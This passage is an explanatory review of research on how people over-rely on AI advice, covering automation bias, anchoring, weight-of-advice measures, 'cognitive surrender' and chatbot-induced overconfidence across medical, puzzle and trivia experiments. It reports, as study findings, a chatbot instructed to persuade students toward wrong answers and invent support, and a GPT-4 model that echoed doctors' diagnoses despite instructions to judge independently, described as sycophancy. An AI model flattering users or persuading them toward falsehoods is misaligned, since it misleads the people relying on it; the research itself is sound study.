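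Doctors given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the cases with planted errors. The gap would be even larger for the doctors who consulted ChatGPT, assuming its errors did not affect those who ignored it.

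Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice rather than with no advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also cannot show whether it helped, though it clearly did not fully protect them from wrong advice. The same researchers have since tested a way of prompting doctors to check AI advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

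Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the scores alone cannot confirm this, because two doctors can get the same low score for different reasons. One might copy ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis without rereading the case, which Shaw and Nave would call "cognitive surrender". Another might compare ChatGPT's argument with the case notes and find it convincing. Only the first has let the output replace their own weighing of the evidence, although they could have checked it with the other resources available and about 12 minutes per case.

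The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, concludes that early evidence suggests relying on AI tools can encourage automation bias. The experiments with radiologists and doctors are good evidence that people accept wrong outputs, but much weaker evidence that using AI makes people more prone to do so over time, because they did not follow anyone through months of use.

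### Following a robot into danger

In a 2024 study at the University of California, Merced, people made simulated life-or-death decisions, and about two-thirds changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was in fact random, but participants could not have known this, and someone who is unsure of an answer may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion.

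A newer study from the university, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, gave participants much clearer evidence that the robot was unreliable. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five people followed a robot into danger in virtual reality, even after seeing it lose its way and admit its mistakes. 홍 (2026) describes the experiment in more detail in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article from the Korean news site Insight.

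About 300 students followed a robot guide through a digital copy of a real laboratory. The robot took two wrong turns and acknowledged them. Then either a simulated fire or a simulated shooting began. In the fire, a device around each participant's neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it, and 59% walked past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot lost power, all of them immediately fled or hid.

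That last result suggests that participants took the emergency seriously and could find safety without help. They therefore had contrary evidence that was easy to use. The guide had already got lost twice, which gave them little reason to think it knew a better way out than the nearest exit. Some participants may still have followed it because they thought the experiment required them to, or knew that virtual flames could not hurt them.

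The robot's appearance also mattered. A humanoid robot led 69% of participants into danger, compared with 49% for a robot that did not look human. Neither reasonable deference nor saving effort easily explains this difference, because a human shape is no evidence that a robot knows the building, and checking for an exit takes the same effort whichever robot is leading. The researchers suggest that severe stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their instinct to stay with others, which is dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Participants who generally liked robots were also more likely to follow one into danger.

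## Anchoring on the AI's answer

A person can examine all the evidence and still end up too close to a wrong AI answer. This may be anchoring, which means adjusting too little away from a value or answer seen first. Automation bias does not describe it well, because the person has done the checking.

### From a wheel of fortune to AI advice

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked participants to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, first by saying whether it was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then by giving a figure. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

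People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. They argued that people do the first few multiplications, adjust upwards from the result and stop too soon.

The anchoring effect is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect (*g* = 0.825), although it was weaker or absent when people had only happened to see a number beforehand. The cause of the effect is less certain. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* strictly tested the explanation that people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon, and found no evidence that they adjust in one direction from it.

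These findings are hard to apply to AI because an AI's answer, unlike a number on a wheel, usually contains relevant information. Any influence the wheel has on an estimate about the United Nations is a mistake, but a person who never moved towards an AI's answer would be ignoring good advice. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, compares this to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. The starting point is sensible, and the only question is whether the buyer then adjusts enough. Collins argues that using information is not a bias just because it made a particular decision worse.

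### Telling anchoring from sensible updating

One test of anchoring is to give people advice that they know is worthless. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt did this in four experiments in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, and participants still moved their estimates towards the advice. The movement remained after the researchers accounted for how much participants meant to use the advice.

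Hütter and Fiedler, in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Participants gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than advice, but those numbers still shifted their final judgments. Participants' confidence was related to how far they moved their judgments only when they believed the number was advice, which suggests that they did not consider the arbitrary numbers informative. So a number can shift an estimate for reasons other than the information people see in it.

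Researchers can separate anchoring from automation bias by changing who appears to have given the advice. If people defer to machines, they should move further towards a computer's answer than towards a person's, while an anchor should have the same effect whatever its source. *Advice taking under uncertainty* found no difference between advice from a human and advice from a computer. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found a difference, but its direction depended on the task. On three tasks, participants changed their first response about six percentage points more often when the advice came from an AI, but on detecting sarcasm they changed it more often when the advice came from a human (39.8% compared with 34.0%). Neither anchoring nor a general deference to machines predicts this reversal. Participants seem instead to have judged which source was likely to be good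 at the task.

Researchers can also vary whether people see the AI's answer before or after the other evidence. The order makes no difference to someone who updates by Bayes' rule, because they multiply their prior odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this property path independence. If people given the same evidence reach different answers depending on the order, the information alone cannot explain the difference. But a person who has already seen the AI's answer may also look less carefully at the case, which would be automation bias. To rule that out, researchers need to know what the person examined.

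### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. For decisions with set options, researchers usually count how often the final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt (2017) points out in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that this measure is much coarser unless each person makes many decisions.

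Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI predicts 70%, and the pathologist settles on 55%. The weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. If the true figure is 45%, the advice has doubled the pathologist's error from 5 points to 10. But if it is 60%, the same change has cut the error from 20 points to 5. The weight alone therefore cannot show whether the pathologist made a mistake.

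Moving halfway is often a good policy. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that in most situations, averaging two estimates gives a better result than trying to choose the better one. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low, the expected squared error of the average is

(person's expected squared error + AI's expected squared error) / 4

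Moving halfway to the AI's answer gives a lower expected squared error than the person's own answer whenever the AI's expected squared error is less than three times the person's. So the pathologist could reasonably move halfway even if the AI is somewhat worse at the task. The best weight to put on the AI's answer is the person's expected squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the AI's. This weight is 0.5 when they are equally accurate and 0.2 when the AI's expected squared error is four times the person's.

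The measure is also undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the first estimate is 40, the advice 41 and the final estimate 43, the weight is 3. Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can distort the average.

Someone who gives advice little weight may still be anchored to their own first estimate. Treffenstädt describes this as an early explanation for why people discount advice, but adds that studies comparing it with other explanations mostly supported the others.

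### The biased Bayesian model

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, proposed a model of anchoring for questions with two possible answers. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds and adds an exponent to each part:

final odds = (own evidence)^α × (AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each of the first two terms is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. For a rational person, all the exponents are 1. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as a β above 1, which means the AI's answer counts for more than it should. A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, in which prior beliefs count for too much.

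Suppose a person's prior beliefs and own evidence together favour "normal" by 3 to 1, but the AI's answer is "cancer". The AI is right 70% of the time for both kinds of case, so its answer favours cancer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. With β = 1, the person still favours "normal" by 3/2.33, or about 1.3 to 1, and keeps that answer. With β = 1.5, the AI's answer counts as 2.33^1.5, or about 3.6 to 1, which outweighs the 3 to 1 for "normal", so the person switches to "cancer". The person switches once β passes about 1.3.

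Now suppose the person has no bias (β = 1) but believes the AI is right 85% of the time. Its answer then favours cancer by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the person switches anyway. An observer who knows only the AI's true accuracy would mistake this for anchoring. To estimate β, researchers therefore need to know how accurate people think the AI is.

The model also treats the person's evidence and the AI's answer as independent once the truth is known. If both come from the same scan, even a β of 1 may be too high, because it counts the shared evidence twice, as in Amin and colleagues' model.

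A large experiment suggests that people do not combine evidence in this way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the AI's prediction.

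The model with exponents predicts that people will change their estimates most when they are unsure. If an AI that is right 70% of the time recommends "over 21", someone who thinks that 50% likely should rise to 70%, while someone who thinks it 5% likely should rise only to about 11%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it agreed with them. Once they thought a person was at least 62% likely to be over 21, a recommendation of "over 21" made almost no difference on average, although under Bayes' rule an informative second opinion should have made them more confident.

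Two other rules fitted the average data better. In both, a belief moves part of the way towards a target that agrees with the advice, much like the shift that weight of advice measures. This resembles a pull towards a value more than a weighing of evidence, but it does not show that participants moved too far. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people do not know how reliable an AI is, there is no single correct Bayesian answer to compare theirs with. Participants who received details of the AI's accuracy showed the same patterns as those who did not.

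### More time to decide

If people stop adjusting away from the AI's answer because it takes effort, more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from details such as their absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, participants saw the AI's prediction alongside each of 36 further cases and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate. It was about 67% accurate on cases of this kind, and the researchers reversed its prediction on eight cases that it had got right.

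On those eight cases, participants rejected the AI's wrong prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Each extra second raised the rate by about one percentage point, a trend that was only just statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). Nobody answered these cases without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reduced anchoring, because extra time might have improved unaided answers just as much.

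A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether it helps to give people more time when the AI is least reliable. The researchers withheld three useful details from the AI so that participants would have information it lacked. One group worked without AI and four worked with it. Two of those four had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of these two also saw whether the confidence was low or high.

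| Arrangement | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI alone | | 60% | 0% |
| Team, same time for every case | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Team, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Team, more time when confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Team, same timing and confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

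The last column shows how strongly wrong advice affected people. Among participants given 25 seconds, those without AI were right on 61.8% of these cases, while those shown a wrong prediction were right on only 37.5%. Extra time alone did not noticeably help participants who saw a wrong prediction. Those who also saw that the AI's confidence was low did significantly better, but the experiment had no group that saw the confidence without the change in timing. They may simply have discounted the AI's answer because its confidence was low, which is reasonable.

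Across the four policies, the teams' overall accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point and was about the same as that of people working alone, because right advice helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. The group that had more time on low-confidence cases but no explanation agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was high (84%, compared with about 88% in the two groups with other timings). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longest on the AI's weakest answers made the AI seem less accurate than it was.

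Collins objects to calling any of this bias. Participants had been told that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases were chosen to match. In the earlier example, a person with that belief switches to the AI's answer without being biased. Collins also notes that whatever made participants less likely to follow wrong advice made them less likely to follow right advice too. This did little harm to their scores here because the AI was no more accurate than they were. If it had been 85% accurate, following it less would have lowered their scores. The experiments are good evidence that a wrong prediction draws people away from answers they would have got right, but the results do not show that participants gave the prediction more weight than they had reason to.

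### Pathologists under time pressure

Participants in a more recent study had far more expertise and were told nothing false about the AI's accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts first worked unaided. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with predictions from a working model, which was very accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown on half of the images.

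| | Average error without AI (points) | Average error with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI, but it also led them into new errors. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right switched to the wrong side after the AI gave a wrong estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The AI led experts to correct a wrong assessment in 29 cases, so by this measure it introduced more errors than it fixed. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

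To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction.

| Assessments | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

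The experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own estimate, and more than the weight of about 30% that people typically give to advice. They relied much more on good advice than on poor advice, but they did not ignore the poor advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

These weights may exaggerate the AI's influence, because no group estimated the images twice without AI. Even if an expert ignored the AI and judged each image afresh in the second round, the new estimates and the AI's predictions would both tend to follow the true percentages, so the model would still give the predictions some weight. The same problem affects the comparison of good and poor advice, because when the AI's prediction is close to the truth, a fresh estimate is also likely to be close to that prediction.

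Rosbach and colleagues also used a version of weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The score for the advice's influence rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a significant difference. But the score ignores whether an expert moved toward the advice or away from it. An expert who first says 40, sees advice of 70 and finally says 30 still scores 0.2.

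The stronger pull under time pressure may also be partly sensible. The countdown made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate but did not affect the AI, so the experts had good reason to rely on it more. They overturned correct judgments no more often with the countdown (19 cases) than without it (19 cases). Their final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be chance.

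### Who answers first

If people anchor on whatever they see first, it should matter whether a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses first. In the other, doctors wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

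Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either doctor-AI team. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant either, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care.

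That result is compatible with anchoring. The AI was better than the doctors at these cases, so a pull towards its answers would have raised their scores. The trial had no planted errors and no separately reported results for cases the AI got wrong, so it cannot show which order is safer when the advice is bad. Besides the order, the groups also differed in how they got the summary, which appeared automatically for doctors who answered first but was optional for the others.

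Some doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, so their answers before and after show directly how the advice changed their decisions. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases). Most of the drops were one point out of four.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard them and analyse each case independently. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list. They did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the doctor's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues link the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can develop when training rewards responses that people rate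 highly.

If the doctors wrote their diagnoses after seeing the AI's list, as the procedure implies, the 3% means they almost never took all three from it. Strong anchoring on the AI should have produced much more overlap. But the researchers made this comparison after the trial, on a small sample, and a doctor could still have taken the most important diagnosis from the AI.

An AI that repeats a doctor's diagnoses is less useful as a second opinion, because it may be copying the doctor's error. People who give advice have the same weakness. OBHDP (2024), a newsletter about research on organisations and decisions, describes a study in which people who wanted to look capable were more likely to mention their own guess when asking for advice. Their advisers thought more highly of them, but their final decisions were less accurate. Software that makes people commit to an answer before they see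 the AI's can therefore keep both opinions independent only if it also hides the person's answer from the AI.

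## Adopting a chatbot's answer without checking it

In most experiments so far, the researchers decided when participants would see the AI's answer. People who use a chatbot decide for themselves whether to ask it, and they can ask before thinking about the question. The chatbot usually gives a complete answer with fluent reasons, so they can finish the task by copying the reply.

### What changes when people choose to ask

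*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research on human advisers, which found that people ask for advice less often when they are sure of their own abilities and more often when they are confident in the adviser. If the same is true of chatbots, wrong answers will mostly reach people who doubt themselves and trust the AI, and these people are probably the least likely to reject a wrong answer.

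A conversation can also be more persuasive than a bare recommendation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 420 students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then returned to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Of those who discussed it with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer, 42% switched, compared with 17% of those who only saw a message saying the wrong answer was correct. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so a chatbot that is simply mistaken might persuade fewer people.

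### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool one part of a task and stays in charge of the rest. Nave's example, in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), is a calculator. Someone who works out how to split a restaurant bill and uses a calculator for the division has offloaded only the arithmetic, while someone who sends a chatbot a photo of the bill and pays whatever it says has surrendered the decision.

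Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They associate automation bias with particular errors of commission and omission, and describe surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. They think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy.

Some critics think the term "cognitive surrender" renames something familiar. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* compares it to older forms of mental laziness and notes that the theologian Peter Berger used the phrase in a religious sense in the 1990s. In *Surrendering to AI*, the newsletter writer iamsofiapires argues that people have always thought this way when tired, rushed or unmotivated.

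Some evidence suggests that surrender differs from offloading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, and contrasted this with calculators and search engines, which saved time without a similar loss. It is harder to separate surrender from automation bias, because copying a chatbot's wrong answer is already a commission error, which is a form of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would include surrender.

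A separate term would be more useful if surrender had different causes from automation bias, but Shaw and Nave did not compare chatbots with older kinds of aid. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's human-like features cause surrender. Their experiments are still valuable evidence of what people do when a chatbot they can consult is wrong.

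### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents, and anyone who doubts an answer can check it in seconds.

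Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked without AI.

| | Consulted the chatbot | Followed its answer after consulting it | Accuracy on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
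| No AI | | | 45.8% |
| AI right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| AI wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

With these accuracies, as calculated earlier, a chatbot has to be right more than about 36% of the time to improve people's scores.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answer 79.8% of the time, but many would have given that answer anyway, because it is the one people tend to think of themselves. If participants who did not open the chat were as accurate as people without AI, which fits the results for both right and wrong advice, then those who got a wrong answer from the chatbot were right about 19% of the time, compared with about 46% if they had worked alone. Out of 100 such cases, people followed the wrong answer in about 80 and gave about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have alone. So the chatbot caused the error for roughly a third of the people who followed its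 wrong answer.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected its answer and got the puzzle right in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count the first outcome as surrender and the second as offloading, but they infer this from people's answers without observing their thinking. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would therefore count as surrendering, while someone who solved the puzzle alone and then glanced at the chat would count as offloading.

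### Time pressure

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with it. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did in 72.3% of cases with the limit and 74.6% without it.

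The pathologists in the previous section gave the AI's prediction more weight when they had a countdown. The difference may be that the prediction was already on their screen, whereas asking a chatbot takes time. Participants with the 30-second limit opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%). When they rejected a wrong answer, they also had less time to find the right one. In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then answered correctly in only 6.2% of cases.

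Correct answers from the chatbot more than made up for the lack of time. Under time pressure, people who used it on at least two puzzles scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who had no AI and no time limit scored 46.9%.

### Payment and feedback

The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

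| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, and slightly raised the rate at which they followed right advice. But people also became much better at solving the puzzles alone, which gave them more reason to reject wrong answers. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 11.7 percentage points compared with working alone when they had neither payment nor feedback, and by 18.7 points when they had both. Each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between these losses could be chance, but nothing suggests that payment and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.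 Participants who received both averaged 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it, so a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them.

Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their results cannot show which one mattered. Jones and colleagues varied feedback separately. Their participants first had four conversations with a chatbot that was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against a participant's correct answer. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% changed their answer if the chatbot had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% changed their answer if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, which was not a significant difference.

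An earlier experiment by the same researchers used the questions people were least sure of, again without feedback. A chatbot that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations persuaded 89% of participants, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. In these experiments, people learned to distrust a bad chatbot within a few conversations, but only when they found out that it had been wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject at work may never learn that its answer was wrong.

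### Trust and reasoning ability

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to consult Shaw and Nave's chatbot and to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. Each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, cut those odds by about three-quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but when they did, they were not significantly less likely to follow a wrong answer. All three traits predicted whether people followed the chatbot when Shaw and Nave combined the experiments, but only trust did in the second experiment alone.

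The result for intelligence does not show that more intelligent people defer less, because they can solve more of the puzzles and so more often have a right answer to compare with the chatbot's. A better test would include only people whose first answer was right. Riedl and Weidmann did this and found no effect of ability, but Shaw and Nave could not because they did not record first answers.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

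Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether a chatbot makes people answer questions they would otherwise have left blank. Shaw and Nave did not measure this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Few web pages describe such details, so the language model Step 3.5 Flash was nearly always wrong.

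In Study 1a, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI but only 6% when they could ask the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of their requests, so Study 1b used stored replies from Study 1a. Participants in Study 1b declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Studies 2 to 4 added payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically. Each table cell gives the share of questions without AI, then with it.

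| Study | Payment | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 88% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 2, the share of wrong answers was 34 percentage points higher with AI. About half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the other half from people who would have been right. Only one or two of the 18 stored replies match an answer that the researchers accepted, so a participant who copied every reply would have scored roughly 6% to 11%. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

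In an interview reported in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people an AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live chatbot. However, participants answered "I don't know" about as rarely when the reply appeared automatically as when they had to ask for it. This may be because unpaid participants in Studies 2 and 3 asked for advice on more than five of the six questions anyway.

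### What payment for accuracy changed

Paid participants asked the AI for advice less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. With AI available, their share of right answers was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. In Studies 3 and 4, they said "I don't know" somewhat more often, though still far less than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people more willing to decline, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. Payment had a small effect whether or not AI was available, and AI had a large effect on both paid and unpaid participants.

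Payment may not have had a larger effect because it gives people a reason to be careful about answers they doubt, and participants with AI had few doubts. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering must have seemed worthwhile to most of them. Without AI, average confidence was 37.7, and declining would often have been the better choice. By the payment rules, the average participant lost 36 to 39 cents with AI and 3 to 7 cents without it.

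### Why the questions had to be ones the AI gets wrong

When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may simply have learned the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI's answers were almost useless. People must therefore have said "I don't know" less often because they had an answer available, rather than because the answer was good.

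The researchers also conclude that the fall cannot reflect sensible delegation, but participants didn't know that the AI was wrong. Someone who has forgotten a film, or never seen it, may reasonably expect an AI to know more about it. People can't check the colour of a turtle by thinking about it, as they can the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked it up. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to an available answer, but weaker evidence that they were unreasonable to do so.

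These results also don't measure how often AI systems are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that led AI systems to make errors. When they put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The researchers also did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when an AI is usually right.

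### Confidence in wrong answers

In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6. Those with AI reported 75.9, even though they answered only 10% of questions correctly. The 29.6 average probably includes low ratings from people who declined to answer, but even if all of those ratings were zero, the people who did answer would have averaged only about 36.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants' confidence rose from 65.3% without AI to 77.0% with it. The chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles but still raised average accuracy from about 46% to about 51%, so some of the extra confidence was justified. However, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.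 Their confidence was therefore little help in identifying the chatbot's errors, although more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right overall.

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* reports that AI advice could make people overconfident in a study where 458 participants classified images. The effect was weaker when they could also see how certain the AI was.

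AI advice can reduce a person's errors and still lead to worse results if it makes them confident in wrong answers they would otherwise have checked. Suppose a doctor misreads 10 scans out of 100 but is unsure about 8 of those 10 and shows them to a colleague, who corrects 6, leaving 4 errors. Now suppose that with AI advice the doctor misreads only 8 scans but is sure of all 8. The doctor shows none of them to the colleague, so all 8 errors remain.

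If the doctor had to decide immediately and had nobody to ask, the extra confidence would do no harm and the AI would prevent two errors. Confidence matters when people use it to decide whether to get a second opinion, order another test or put off an irreversible decision. It also matters when colleagues rely on it, because they know a question is still open when someone says "I don't know" but have no reason to look into it after a confident wrong answer.

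### When AI advice lowers confidence

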